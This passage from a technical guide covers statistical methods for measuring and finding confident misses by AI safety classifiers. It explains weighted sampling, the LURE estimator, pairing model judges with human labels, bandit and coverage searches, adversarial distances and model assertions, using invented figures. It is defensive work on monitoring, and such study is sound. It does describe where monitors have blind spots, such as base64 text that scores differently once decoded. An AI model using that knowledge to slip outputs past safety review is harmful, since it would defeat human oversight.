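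Small reviewing errors can greatly distort the estimate when unsafe outputs are rare. If reviewers wrongly mark 1% of safe outputs as unsafe, the 480 draws will produce about five false finds alongside one real one. The estimate would then be about 11,500 confident misses, six times the true number. Reviewing every find a second time takes only a handful of labels and removes most of this error. The team should mix these finds with the "safe" labels it is rechecking, so the second reviewer doesn't know which is which.

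### Combining random and chosen reviews

Suppose the team draws its other 4,500 reviews at random from the uncertain band. The random share already includes 15 outputs from that band, so reviewers see 4,515 of its 30,000 outputs, and each one represents about 6.6. Each random case in the confident safe band represents 960,000/480, or 2,000 outputs. Multiplying the number of unsafe outputs found in each band by its selection weight (6.6 or 2,000) gives an estimate of the band's total number of unsafe outputs.

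| Band (invented figures) | Reviewed | Selection weight | Unsafe found, on average | Estimated unsafe | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident safe | 480 | 2,000 | 0.96 | 1,920 | 1,960 |
| Uncertain | 4,515 | 6.6 | 1,354.5 | 9,000 | 190 |
| Confident unsafe | 5 | 2,000 | 4.75 | 9,500 | 970 |
| Whole pool | 5,000 | | about 1,360 | 20,420 | 2,200 |

Without the weights, the team would conclude that 27% of the pool was unsafe. With them, its estimates average about 2%, which is correct, but the estimate from any single round can be far off. This is because the confident safe band adds 0, 2,000 or 4,000 to the estimated total of unsafe outputs, depending on whether reviewers find none, one or two there. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value.

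The calculation works for the uncertain band only because the team sampled at random within it. Ordinary uncertainty sampling would take the 4,500 outputs with scores closest to 0.5, and their labels could not be generalized to the rest of the band. The estimate for the other 25,500 outputs would then depend on about 13 random reviews, and the standard error of the total would rise from 2,200 to about 3,900. Random sampling within the band avoids this and still gives the classifier 4,500 labels for uncertain outputs.

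### Dividing the budget for measurement

Wei and colleagues give the division of labels that minimises the standard error:

labels for a band = total labels × N σ / (sum of N σ over all bands)

N is the number of outputs in the band, and σ is the standard deviation of their labels, which is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share that are unsafe. In the invented pool, σ is 0.045 in the confident safe band and 0.46 in the uncertain band. The confident safe band is 32 times as large as the uncertain band, so it should still get 73% of the labels.

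| Division of 5,000 reviews | Confident safe | Uncertain | Confident unsafe | Unsafe outputs found | Standard error of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% random, the rest uncertain | 480 | 4,515 | 5 | 1,360 | 2,200 |
| Extra draws from the confident bands | 1,500 | 3,400 | 100 | 1,118 | 1,150 |
| All random | 4,800 | 150 | 50 | 102 | 1,320 |
| Best for measurement | 3,646 | 1,169 | 185 | 534 | 830 |

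The second row looks like a good compromise. It nearly halves the standard error of the first and still finds 82% as many unsafe outputs.

A team doesn't know σ in advance, so Wei and colleagues recommend estimating it from a small labelled pilot sample in each band. A pilot of 50 outputs from the confident safe band would find nothing unsafe 90% of the time, which would make the estimated σ zero and leave the band with no more labels. To prevent this, the researchers add one imaginary violation and one imaginary acceptable output to each pilot. When the pilot finds nothing unsafe, the band's estimated rate is then 1/52, almost ten times the true rate, and the band gets about 89% of the remaining labels. This is more than the ideal share, but for safety it is better to give this band too many labels than too few.

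In a test on news comments, the best version of this method needed about half as many labels as random sampling. On six Reddit forums, it saved 15–42% of labels with a classifier trained on data from a different forum. On r/legaladvice, the forum with the fewest personal attacks, 1.5% of visible comments contained one. Estimating that rate to within 20% still required about 5,000 labels, compared with 7,600 for random sampling. Using more bands did not help when violations were rare, because each band's pilot sample was too small.

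*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) proposes a method that also varies the selection probability within each band. The team divides the labels among the bands in proportion to their size, then draws outputs within each band in proportion to a score that should be higher for likely errors, such as the classifier's uncertainty. Each error is weighted by its probability of selection under a uniform random draw from the band, divided by its actual probability of selection. Every output must have some chance of selection, but the score doesn't need to be calibrated.

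With 100 labels on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the method's mean squared error was about a ninth of random sampling's. The benefit depended on the data. With 50 labels on a breast cancer dataset, drawing by score without bands did slightly worse than random sampling, and adding the bands made it 1.65 times as efficient. On another digit dataset, drawing by score alone did better than combining it with bands. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro show that when the score predicts errors poorly, the method can do worse than ordinary sampling within bands.

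A signal that is very good for finding confident misses can still be of little help in estimating how many there are. In the example from the section on selection rules, a second model helped the team find misses roughly fifteen times as fast, but 70% of the misses are among the 940,000 outputs in the band that it didn't flag. If the team uses 1,500 labels on the band, the best division assigns only about 130 to the flagged outputs and lowers the standard error from 1,110 to 1,000. Assigning half the labels to the flagged outputs would raise it to 1,300, because too few would remain for the unflagged outputs, where most of the misses are.

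### The LURE estimator

Fixed bands are easy to handle, but many selection rules change the probabilities after every label. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, derived weights for this case. Their levelled unbiased risk estimator (LURE) is

LURE = (1/M) × Σ v_m L_m

v_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1) q_m) − 1]

- N is the number of outputs in the pool and M is the number reviewed.
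- m is an output's place in the order of selection, from 1 to M.
- q_m is the probability with which the rule picked that output at step m, among those not yet reviewed.
- L_m is the loss, which can be 1 if the classifier was wrong about the output and 0 if it was right.

At step m, N − m + 1 outputs remain, so a random draw would pick each with probability 1/(N − m + 1). The fraction inside the square brackets is this probability divided by the rule's probability of picking the output. If the two are equal, the bracket is zero and the output gets a weight of 1. The weight is above 1 if the rule was less likely than a random draw to pick the output, and below 1 if it was more likely. The factor (N − M)/(N − m) reduces the correction as the team reviews more of the pool. If the team reviews everything, all the weights are 1 and LURE is the ordinary average.

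Suppose that at each step the rule picks from the whole pool with probability 10% and otherwise draws at random from the uncertain band. A confident safe output then has about a tenth of the chance it would have under random selection, so its weight v is about 10. The pool holds 200 outputs for every review, so this output stands for about 2,000, as before. For an uncertain output, v falls from 0.038 at the first step to 0.028 at the last, and the number of outputs it stands for falls from 7.6 to 5.7, because each output left in the band is more likely to be picked as the band empties.

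Farquhar and colleagues first built a simpler version, the plain unbiased risk estimator (PURE), with the weight

1/(N q_m) + (M − m)/N

PURE is also right on average, but it gives early picks more weight than late ones even when selection is random. If the team picks five of ten outputs at random, the first pick gets a weight of 1.4 and the fifth gets 0.6. These uneven weights add noise for no benefit. Farquhar and colleagues advise always using LURE, though the two differ very little when the team reviews 5,000 of a million outputs.

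In a test on unbalanced handwritten digits, the unweighted average overstated the model's loss because the selection rule favoured hard examples. LURE removed the bias, with the same or less variation between runs. LURE's estimates were much noisier in a linear regression test, where the selection rule was poor. In theory, a rule that picked each output with probability proportional to its loss would make the estimate exact after a single label. That would require knowing the losses beforehand, and the classifier's guess at the loss is worst when it confidently misses a problem.

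These results assume that the classifier being measured was not trained on the labels. A team can meet this condition by using each week's labels to measure the current classifier before retraining on them. The section on correcting the training data discusses whether to use the same weights in training.

### Outputs with no chance of selection

LURE needs every output in the pool to have some chance of selection. Farquhar and colleagues show that if a group of outputs has none, those outputs drop out of the calculation, and on average

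LURE = true loss − (total loss of the outputs with no chance)/N

In the invented pool, the classifier is wrong about 12,920 outputs, or 1.29%. A rule that draws only from the uncertain band excludes 2,420 of these errors, so the team's estimate of the error rate averages 1.05%, which is 0.24 percentage points too low. Labeling more outputs from that band would only bring the estimate closer to 1.05%. The team would also always estimate that there are zero confident misses, because the rule never samples them.

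An epsilon-greedy rule avoids the problem. With probability ε (epsilon) it picks at random from the whole pool, and otherwise it follows the usual selection rule. The next table shows the drawback of this rule, assuming that the usual rule draws at random from the uncertain band and that the team uses LURE without correcting for band sizes.

| ε | Outputs represented by one confident case | Average estimate of errors (true number 12,920) | Standard error, roughly |
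|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none selected | 10,500 | 180 |
| 2% | 10,000 | 12,920 | 4,900 |
| 10% | 2,000 | 12,920 | 2,200 |
| 20% | 1,000 | 12,920 | 1,600 |
| 50% | 400 | 12,920 | 1,000 |
| 100% | 200 | 12,920 | 1,600 |

In a single round, an ε of 2% gives a worse estimate than no random draws. The draws usually include no confident error, and each one they do include adds 10,000 to the estimate. Averaging over rounds reduces random variation but not bias, so over ten similar rounds the standard error with an ε of 2% falls to about 1,550, while the estimate without random draws is still 2,420 too low. An ε of 50% gives a better estimate than purely random selection because it provides enough labels for both the confident and the uncertain outputs.

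A softmax rule also gives every output a chance of being selected. It makes the selection probability proportional to e^(β × uncertainty), so a larger β favours uncertain outputs more strongly. The result is very sensitive to β. With the entropies assumed earlier, 0.08 bits in the confident bands and 0.8 in the uncertain one, about 2,300 of 5,000 reviews go to the confident safe band at β = 5, but only about 120 at β = 10. Each output reviewed in that band represents about 400 outputs at β = 5 and 8,200 at β = 10. Epsilon-greedy is safer for most teams because they can set the minimum selection probability directly.

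OpenAI's 2022 audit of its labellers, described earlier, could not select undesired texts that a labeller had passed and the model had scored low. Markov and colleagues explain that they learned little from auditing labels at random, because undesired texts were so rare that labellers and auditors agreed almost all the time. They instead estimated the labellers' recall, the share of undesired texts that labellers had caught, from the ten texts per category that the model had scored above 50%.

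Suppose a category has 100 undesired texts, and the model scores 80 of them above 50%. If labellers catch 72 of those 80 and only 8 of the other 20, their true recall is 80%, but the audit would estimate 90% on average. The audit could reveal careless labelling of texts the model scored above 50%, but not undesired texts to which it confidently gave low scores. Adding ten random low-scoring texts would not have fixed this, because if 0.2% of such texts are unsafe, ten have only a 2% chance of including one.

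A second check at OpenAI could include texts with low scores. The team periodically split its training data in half, trained a model on each half and used it to score the other half. The team then flagged texts where the model disagreed with the existing label, audited a sample of them, and relabelled them all if more than 30% of the sample was mislabelled. This catches isolated mistakes, but if labellers made the same mistake throughout the data, both models would probably learn it and agree with the wrong labels.

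### Pairing model ratings with human labels

Several designs from 2026 use cheap model ratings to get more out of a small human sample. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, describes a two-stage version. A model rates every output, and people then label a subsample chosen with known probabilities. For a simple rate, the estimate is

average model rating + (1/N) × Σ (human label − model rating)/selection probability

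where the sum covers only the outputs that people reviewed. The second term corrects the model's errors. If the model rates every output "safe", the first term is zero and the second is just the weighted count of unsafe outputs that people found. The estimate is right on average however bad the model is, because the team controls the selection probabilities. Kim does assume that the human labels are correct.

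A good model reduces the number of labels a team needs. If n* is the number it would need without the model and R² is the squared correlation between the model's predictions and the human labels, Kim's variance formula gives

human labels needed = N / [1 + (N/n* − 1)/(1 − R²)]

With n* = 200, R² = 0.7 and 2,000 model ratings, 65 human labels are enough. More model ratings can't reduce this below n* × (1 − R²), which is 60 here. Kim also suggests using more human labels for the types of output on which the model is less reliable. In one example with two groups of 500 outputs, R² is 0.8 in the first group and 0.3 in the second. The most efficient design needs 94 human labels, 33 from the first group and 61 from the second, while a badly balanced design needs 195 for the same precision.

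For confident misses, the second model barely reduces the number of human labels needed. In the invented pool, it catches 30% of these misses with a false-alarm rate of 2%, but nearly everything it flags is safe, so its R² within the confident safe band is only 0.8%. The team would need about 1,490 human labels instead of 1,500. Kim's formula also requires an estimate of R² from a pilot study, and a pilot that contains no confident misses can't provide one for this band.

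Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, let the audit probabilities change as labels arrive. Their method handles each item in a stream as follows:

1. Several models rate the item.
2. The system calculates an audit probability, which may depend on the ratings and all earlier labels but can't fall below a fixed minimum.
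3. A random draw with that probability decides whether a person labels the item.
4. The system updates its estimate, weighting each human label by one divided by its audit probability.

The system audits uniformly until it has at least 30 labels. It then learns to predict how variable the human label is for each kind of item, and audits in proportion to the predicted standard deviation. The best division of labels among bands follows the same principle. The resulting intervals remain valid however often the team looks at them, so it can stop as soon as the estimate is precise enough.

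In a simulation with 10,000 items, this rule needed 10.4% fewer labels than uniform auditing to reach an interval 0.06 wide. Auditing the items on which the models were uncertain did about as well as uniform auditing, and auditing those on which they disagreed did markedly worse. Disagreement sampling may therefore be an inefficient way to measure errors, even if a team finds it useful for finding them. In a test on real data, which measured how often a DeepSeek model agreed with people's preferences between chatbot answers, the method reached an interval 0.10 wide with about 870 labels, while the best competing method needed about 1,100.

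The intervals also remained valid when all the models failed together on about 8% of the items, because their validity depends on the random draws and not on the models. But Gao and colleagues assume that human labels contain no errors and that the mix of items doesn't change over time, and a new attack would break the second assumption. They tested rates between about 50% and 62%, where an interval 0.10 wide is useful, but that interval would be fifty times as wide as the rate in the invented pool's confident safe band. The adaptive rule may not help much there either. If a blind spot looks uniformly safe from earlier labels, the rule lowers its audit probability to the minimum, and the chance of finding the error depends on how high the team set that minimum.

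Other designs make stronger demands on the sample. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) estimates a failure rate from a small set with human and model labels and a much larger set with model labels only. It assumes that both are random samples of the same traffic. In its simplest form, this kind of correction is

failure rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate)/(share of failures caught − false-alarm rate)

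A correction that works well for common failures can be very unstable for rare ones. In the confident safe band, the second model flags 2.056% of outputs, so the formula gives (0.02056 − 0.02)/(0.3 − 0.02), or 0.2%. If the team estimated the false-alarm rate at 1.9% instead of 2%, the result would be 0.56%, or about 5,300 confident misses instead of 1,920.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) presents a method for limiting the error rate of a judge model. When the judge is uncertain, it searches the web for evidence, and if it is still uncertain, it leaves the case to a person. The method uses human-labelled examples to set a certainty threshold that, with high confidence, keeps the error rate among the judge's own verdicts below a chosen level. The examples must be a random sample of the cases the judge will face, so labels collected by uncertainty sampling can't be used. The limit also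 applies to the average error rate over all the judge's verdicts, so it can hide a blind spot, just as a calibration check can.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends drawing the items for human labelling completely at random, disclosing when this was impossible, and tuning the judge on different items. If two systems are being compared on the same items, people should label each selected item for both systems. The paper also recommends at least 30 human labels for each condition and measure. Thirty may be enough for a common quality such as helpfulness, but a random sample of 30 outputs from the invented pool's confident safe band would include no unsafe outputs 94% of the time.

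## Searching confident predictions with an algorithm

Random reviews can show roughly how many confident misses there are, but they find too few to retrain a classifier or to learn what the misses have in common. If the misses resemble one another, an algorithm can find more by directing reviewers to outputs similar to the misses they have already found.

### Partitions and a bandit

Lakkaraju and colleagues designed a search that treats the model as a black box. It needs only the model's label and confidence for each item, so a team can use it on a classifier that it rents from another company. The search has four steps:

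1. Choose a critical class, meaning a label that is costly when wrong, and keep only the items to which the model gave that label with confidence above a threshold.
2. Divide these items into partitions with similar features and similar confidence.
3. Draw one item at random from every partition and ask a person for its true label.
4. Use the labels so far to choose the next partition, draw an item from it, and repeat until the review budget runs out.

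For a safety team the critical class is "safe", and the errors it finds are confident misses.

Step 2 starts from a list of simple patterns, such as "contains the word *dose* and does not contain the word *doctor*", which standard software can extract from the items. Each pattern gets a cost:

cost = λ₁g₁ − λ₂g₂ + λ₃g₃ − λ₄g₄ + λ₅g₅

- g₁ is the total distance between the features of the pattern's items and their average.
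- g₂ is the total distance between those items and the averages of the other patterns.
- g₃ and g₄ are the same two distances for confidence scores.
- g₅ is the number of conditions in the pattern.
- The λs set the importance of each part.

The algorithm repeatedly adds the pattern that covers the most new items per unit of cost, until every item belongs to a partition. Because each partition comes with a short description, a team that finds errors in one can see what its items have in common. The team could then block the model's verdicts for that partition until engineers fix the problem.

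Step 4 is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who must find the best of several slot machines while paying for every pull. Here each partition is a machine and each review is a pull. The utility of a review is

u = 1 − γ × cost if the model was wrong, and −γ × cost if it was right

where the cost of the review lies between 0 and 1 and γ sets how much it matters. Lakkaraju and colleagues set γ to 0.2 and made the cost of a text depend on its length. An error in the longest text was therefore worth 0.8, and a correct verdict on it −0.2.

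The algorithm picks the partition with the highest value of

average utility so far + √(2 ln n / nᵢ)

where nᵢ is the number of labels from partition i and n is the total number of labels. The second term is large for partitions with few labels, so the algorithm keeps returning to them in case their first items were unrepresentative.

Drawing items also uses a partition up. If reviewers have already found most of its errors, its early results overstate what remains. Lakkaraju and colleagues therefore give each earlier label a weight, both in the average and in the counts:

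weight of an earlier label = items left in the partition now / items left just after that label

Suppose a partition starts with 40 items. After ten labels 30 remain, and after twenty labels 20 remain, so the tenth label then has a weight of 20/30, or 0.67. While the algorithm labels nothing from a partition, that partition's weights don't change. Discounted UCB, an older bandit method, reduces the weight of all old results at a constant rate that someone has to choose in advance.

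### How well the search worked

Lakkaraju and colleagues planted the faults in three of their four datasets. They removed subgroups from the training data of two collections of 10,000 sentences, one about films and one for telling subjective from objective statements. They also trained a classifier on only the black dogs and non-black cats in a collection of 25,000 images. In the fourth test, they trained on Amazon reviews of electronics and searched book reviews. Reviewers could label 20% of the items above the 0.65 confidence threshold.

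The researchers first checked whether the partitions concentrated the errors. They calculated the entropy of the partitions' shares of all the unknown unknowns, which is lower when a few partitions hold most of them. It was 32–37% lower than for random partitions of the same sizes. For example, if random partitions gave 4 bits, equivalent to an even spread over 16 partitions, a 35% reduction would give 2.6 bits, equivalent to an even spread over about six. The partitions also concentrated errors better than those produced by k-means, a standard clustering method, whether k-means used features, confidence or both.

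They then measured cumulative regret, which is the utility of the best possible choice of partitions minus the utility the algorithm achieved. Given the same partitions, their bandit had the lowest regret on three datasets, while discounted UCB did slightly better on the Amazon reviews. On the image data, the complete method had lower regret than random selection and than reviewing the least confident items first. It also had lower regret than two rules that picked the items least like the training data, even though those rules used training data that the bandit had no access to.

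In one run on the images, three of the partitions corresponded to white chihuahuas, white cats and brown dogs. The algorithm sampled often from the two dog groups, which were missing from the training data, and seldom from the white cats. It stopped sampling chihuahuas only when none were left.

These results are encouraging, but the conditions favoured the method. Removing a whole subgroup from training data produces the kind of compact blind spot that the method looks for. The budget was also generous. An equivalent budget for the invented pool would be a fifth of its confident safe band, or 192,000 outputs, but the team can review only 5,000 in total.

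### How much clustering helps

The method assumes that confident errors cluster and that the available features can separate those clusters from everything else. The invented pool shows how much the second assumption matters. Suppose the team divides the 960,000 outputs in the confident safe band into 300 clusters, averaging 3,200 outputs each, and reviews five random outputs from each cluster. The blind spot contains 600 outputs, 300 of them unsafe. The table gives the chance that the 1,500 reviews include unsafe outputs from the blind spot.

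| Where the blind spot's 600 outputs are (invented figures) | Share of the cluster made up of its unsafe outputs | Chance of finding at least one | Chance of finding at least two |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a cluster of their own | 50% | 97% | 81% |
| Within one cluster of 3,200 | 9.4% | 39% | 7% |
| Spread evenly over ten clusters of 3,200 | 0.9% each | 38% | 8% |
| Within one cluster of 32,000 | 0.9% | 5% | 0.1% |
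| No clusters, 1,500 random draws from the band | | 37% | 8% |

The first figure is 1 − 0.5⁵ and the second is 1 − (1 − 300/3,200)⁵. As with selection for variety, the benefit depends on whether the blind spot has its own cluster. An oversized cluster makes the search much worse than random draws, but the team can prevent this by splitting large clusters or taking more labels from them.

Even if reviewers find an unsafe output in the cluster that contains the blind spot, it may not stand out, because the 1,500 reviews would also include two or three unsafe outputs from elsewhere in the band, each probably the only one found in its cluster. Reviewers could then check 20 more outputs from every cluster where they found an unsafe one, which would take only roughly 70 more reviews. If the blind spot has its own cluster, about ten of the 20 would be unsafe. If it is in a mixed cluster of 3,200,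 there would be an 86% chance of finding at least one more unsafe output from the blind spot. In an ordinary cluster, the chance of finding another unsafe output would be about 3%.

The bandit is a more gradual version of this follow-up, but with so few labels it can do little to favor high-utility clusters. When each cluster has about five labels, the exploration term is √(2 ln 1,500 / 5), or 1.7, while the average utility cannot exceed 1. After 1,500 reviews, the bandit would have taken about ten labels from the blind spot's cluster and about five from each of the others. It would need roughly 10,000 reviews to label the whole blind spot.

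In *Contradict the Machine* (Vandenhof and Law, 2019), crowd workers see simple rules that approximate the model's behaviour and look for counterexamples. This method gained 32–69% in utility over the search by Lakkaraju and colleagues, but choosing the rules with a bandit instead of at random made no large difference. A team with few reviews could reasonably start with an even split and a follow-up. It can also use the labels from the even split for measurement if it records them separately from the follow-up.

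### Rewarding coverage

A search that collects as many errors as possible may keep finding similar ones. In a cat-and-dog test in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns* (Bansal and Weld, 2018), the first five errors that the best bandit policy found were mostly tabby cats near a cage. Bansal and Weld objected to giving every unknown unknown the same reward. Under that scheme, a near-copy of a known error earns as much as the first error from a new blind spot, showing how far a blind spot extends earns nothing, and an error in an extremely rare kind of input earns as much as one in a common kind.

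Their alternative measures how well the discovered errors cover the confident predictions:

U = Σ cₓ × (similarity of x to the most similar error found)

The sum covers every confident prediction x, and cₓ is the model's confidence in it. Similarity is e^(−d/σ), where d is the distance between the two items' features and σ sets how quickly similarity decreases as d grows.

Suppose a pool contains one group of 600 similar outputs and another of 400. The similarity between two outputs is 0.8 if they are in the same group and zero otherwise, and the classifier's confidence is always 0.99. The first error found in the larger group adds about 475 to U. A second error in that group adds only 0.2, while a first error in the smaller group adds about 317. A uniform reward would count each of these three errors as 1.

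Finding the best set of reviews for this utility is computationally intractable, so Bansal and Weld use a greedy search. At each step it picks the item with the highest product of two quantities, the estimated chance that the item is an error and the coverage that it would add if it were. The first quantity comes from the item's cluster:

chance of error = (λ × initial estimate + errors found in the cluster) / (λ + labels from the cluster)

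With λ = 5 and an initial estimate of 1%, two errors in five labels would raise a cluster's estimate to 20.5%.

Bansal and Weld tested the search on their own versions of the four datasets, because Lakkaraju and colleagues had not published theirs. The search's coverage utility was 24–46% higher than the bandit's. On average, it reached 60.9% of the utility of a greedy search given the locations of all the errors in advance. The bandit did worse than reviewing the least confident items first. Bansal and Weld acknowledge that this was expected, because they scored the bandit on a goal it wasn't designed for.

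The argument for coverage is convincing for a team that wants to know what kinds of error its classifier makes, because five examples from five blind spots are more useful to it than 25 from one. The uniform reward better suits a team that needs training examples for a known blind spot.

The coverage formula has a drawback for safety work: it counts every output near an error, including those the classifier got right. An error surrounded by 3,200 similar but harmless outputs can therefore score higher than an error in a group of 600, half of them unsafe. The formula also has no term for how serious an error is.

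### Errors beyond what the confidence predicts

A calibrated model is wrong on 30% of the predictions it makes with 0.7 confidence, so finding those errors reveals nothing new about the model. Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, raise this objection to both earlier searches, which count any error above the 0.65 confidence threshold as a discovery.

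Maurer and Bennette also found a flaw in the coverage utility, which rewards finding errors near confident predictions, though the errors themselves can have fairly low confidence. They ran the coverage search on 1,000 random samples of 1,000 items from each of the four datasets, with 100 reviews per sample. Reviewing the least confident items first achieved higher coverage utility than the search on every dataset. Bansal and Weld had reported the opposite on the same data, using test sets of up to 5,000 items. The ranking of the two methods may therefore depend on details such as pool size, and a published comparison is weak evidence about which would do better on another company's outputs.

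The replacement borrows from the problem of where to build warehouses, where each site brings a reward and customers should live close to one:

W = Σ ln(1/(1 − c_q)) − average distance from each item to the nearest error found

The sum covers the errors found, and c_q is the model's confidence in error q. An error at 0.65 confidence adds 1.05, one at 0.9 adds 2.3 and one at 0.99 adds 4.6. For a calibrated model, 1/(1 − c) is the average number of reviews needed to find one error at that confidence, which is about 3 at 0.65 and 100 at 0.99. The logarithm stops the search from using all its reviews on extremely rare errors. The second term favours errors that are spread out. The two terms have no common unit, so their balance depends on how a team scales its features.

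The search again picks the item with the highest expected gain. It estimates the chance of an error with a small statistical model based on the item's features and confidence, and it refits the model after every label.

To compare searches with different goals, Maurer and Bennette introduced the standardized discovery ratio (SDR), adapted from a statistic that compares deaths among patients with the number expected from their initial risk:

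SDR = errors found / Σ (1 − confidence)

The sum covers all reviewed items, so it is the number of errors that the model's confidence predicts. A ratio of 1 means reviewers found as many errors as expected. On the two sets of sentences, where the classifiers were most overconfident just above the threshold, all four searches had similar ratios. On the Amazon reviews and the images, the overconfidence was at higher confidence levels, and the new search usually had the highest ratio. Its median ratio on the images was 1.2 times that of the coverage search and 1.6 times those of the bandit and the least-confident-first rule.

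This ratio is useful for safety review only if the team calculates it separately for each cluster. Suppose again that every output in the confident safe band has a score of 0.01 and that the blind spot has its own cluster. If reviewers label five outputs from each of the 300 clusters, the scores predict 15 unsafe outputs in total, but reviewers find about five. The overall SDR is therefore 0.33, which suggests that the classifier is cautious. In the blind spot's cluster, the scores predict 0.05 unsafe outputs and reviewers find 2.5 on average, a ratio of 50.

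A high ratio from five labels is weak evidence by itself. A single unsafe output in an ordinary cluster gives a ratio of 1/0.05, or 20, and the team can expect two or three such clusters by chance. With the 20 follow-up reviews, the team would quickly tell these clusters apart from the blind spot.

### Using small changes to find fragile verdicts

Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020), in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, made the SDR the goal of the search and retested the earlier methods on three image classifiers with different faults. The first had no black cats in its training data. The second was trained on colour photographs of faces but tested on greyscale ones. The third, which classified footwear, was trained for too long and overfitted its training data. The researchers first corrected each classifier's confidence with temperature scaling, so that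 general overconfidence would explain fewer of the errors.

Each search reviewed 50 items from a sample of 2,000, and the researchers repeated this 1,000 times. On the animals and the footwear, the bandit and the coverage search found about as many errors as the confidence scores predicted (ratios close to 1). On the grey faces they found nearly twice as many as predicted, but so did random selection, because the classifier was overconfident about much of that dataset.

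The retest also contradicts the original result for the bandit. On a simple count of errors, the bandit's own measure for images, the coverage search and the least-confident-first rule found the most. The budget may explain the difference, since a bandit needs labels to learn which partitions are worth exploring, and the retest's 50 reviews covered 2.5% of the sample, compared with 20% in the original. The different classifiers may also have contributed. A safety team can review only a small share of its confident predictions, so its position is closer to the retest.

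The results gave little support to Bansal and Weld's worry about repeated finds. All the searches covered the sample about equally well, as measured by the average distance from each item to the nearest reviewed one. There may have been too few reviews for the bandit to settle on one rich group.

The new method starts from the idea that some confident verdicts are unusually fragile. For each image, it looks for a slightly altered version that receives a different verdict, then calculates

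adversarial distance = size of the change − usual size of the change at that confidence

To find a change that alters the classifier's verdict on an image, the algorithm starts from a heavily distorted image with a different verdict and moves it step by step towards the original, keeping the verdict different. People then review the images with the lowest adversarial distance, meaning those that needed the smallest change. The calculation needs no human labels, but it runs the classifier many times per image.

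On the animal images, this search found errors at four times the predicted rate after 20 reviews and at more than twice the rate after 50. The items it selected had about the same confidence as randomly selected ones, so the gain didn't come from choosing less certain predictions. Many of the errors were light-coloured dogs or dogs on light backgrounds that the classifier had labelled as cats. The falling ratio suggests that the signal is strongest for the first few reviews. Bennette and colleagues propose using those reviews to start a search that learns from its labels.

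*Generalized Adversarial Distances to Efficiently Discover Classifier Errors* (2021) adapts the method to other kinds of data and classifiers. For text, a team could count how many words it must change to turn a "safe" verdict into "unsafe", then compare that count with the counts for other outputs that have the same score. This could find unsafe outputs that the classifier passes because of one reassuring phrase, but probably not a blind spot where it gives the wrong verdict however the text is worded.

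### Rules that flag suspicious outputs

Engineers sometimes know that a set of outputs can't all be right without knowing which one is wrong. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) describes how to turn such knowledge into short programs called model assertions. Each assertion reads a model's inputs and outputs and returns a severity score, where zero means it found nothing suspicious.

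One of their assertions flags a car that disappears from a video and reappears moments later. Another flags cases where a camera model and a laser-sensor model give different locations for the vehicles. A third flags a diagnosis from a heart recording that switches to another and back within 30 seconds, because medical guidelines require at least 30 seconds of signal to diagnose the condition.

Each assertion took at most 60 lines of code. The researchers checked 50 flagged cases for each one and found that the model was wrong in 88–100% of them. In the video test, they also looked at the ten most confident errors that each assertion had flagged. The model was more confident about some of these errors than about 94% of its detections. The researchers reported confidence percentiles only for the video system, so it isn't clear how often assertions catch very confident errors in other systems.

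When several assertions fire, a bandit algorithm divides the reviews among them. After each round of retraining, it calculates how much less often each assertion fires and allocates 75% of the next round's reviews in proportion to these reductions. It splits the other 25% evenly among the assertions so that none goes unexplored. On street video, the resulting detector reached a target accuracy with 40% fewer labels than random or uncertainty sampling. On heart recordings, with only one assertion, the method roughly matched uncertainty sampling.

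Under this division, an assertion whose count doesn't fall after retraining gets only its share of the 25%, even though the errors it flags may be the ones that most need attention. A count can also fall because the classifier has become consistently wrong. It would be safer to guarantee every assertion a minimum number of reviews until people have looked at what it flags.

Similar checks for text could flag an output that is scored "safe" when its translation is scored "unsafe", or a base64 text whose score changes sharply after decoding. Such rules would be useful even with much lower precision than Kang and colleagues achieved. Suppose a rule flags 1,000 outputs in the confident safe band and 100 of them are unsafe. Reviewing 200 of the flagged outputs would find about 20 confident misses, compared with 0.4 from 200 random draws.

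But precision doesn't show how many errors an assertion misses. Many of the assertions came from failures that engineers had already noticed, so they are best at finding more errors of a known kind.

### Evidence from language models

Most tests of these searches so far have used small text classifiers or images, and few seem to have used the outputs of current language models. Two studies from 2025 are relevant to the two assumptions, but neither tests the full method on safety verdicts.

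The first question is whether errors cluster. In *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, Song, Ding and colleagues (2025) used 28.8 million Wikipedia paragraphs to search for factual errors by eight language models. The search begins with 40 random paragraphs. OpenAI's GPT-4o writes multiple-choice questions about each, and the tested model answers them. If the model gets more than half of a paragraph's questions wrong, the algorithm looks for paragraphs with similar embeddings and tests 40 of those next. It also stops using a paragraph as a starting point if the paragraphs found from it produce few errors.

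The error rate rose as the search went on, as one would expect if errors cluster by subject. Across the eight models, 38% of the answers were wrong, compared with 30% for AutoBencher, an earlier method, on the same number of questions. For DeepSeek-V3, the figures were 42% and 26%. Five students checked 1,000 of the questions against the source paragraphs and found no errors in the answer key.

The search produced a modest gain, under much easier conditions than safety review. Roughly a third of the answers were wrong, so the search had many errors to follow from the start. In the invented band, by contrast, a first batch of 40 random outputs would contain no unsafe output 92% of the time. The study could also check answers against a key, whereas a safety team needs a person to judge each output. The study also counted all errors, not only confident ones.

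The second assumption is that the features can separate the errors from other outputs. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) tested how many human labels a simple classifier needs to recognise a group of online comments from the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. Each label records whether a selected comment belongs to the group.

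Groups defined by identity, such as comments about women or Christians, needed only a few hundred labels, but those defined by readers' reactions, such as disagreement or sadness, hardly improved with fewer than 1,000. Zhang and colleagues suggest that groups with shared vocabulary are easier to recognise. This is worrying for blind spots such as subtly bad advice.

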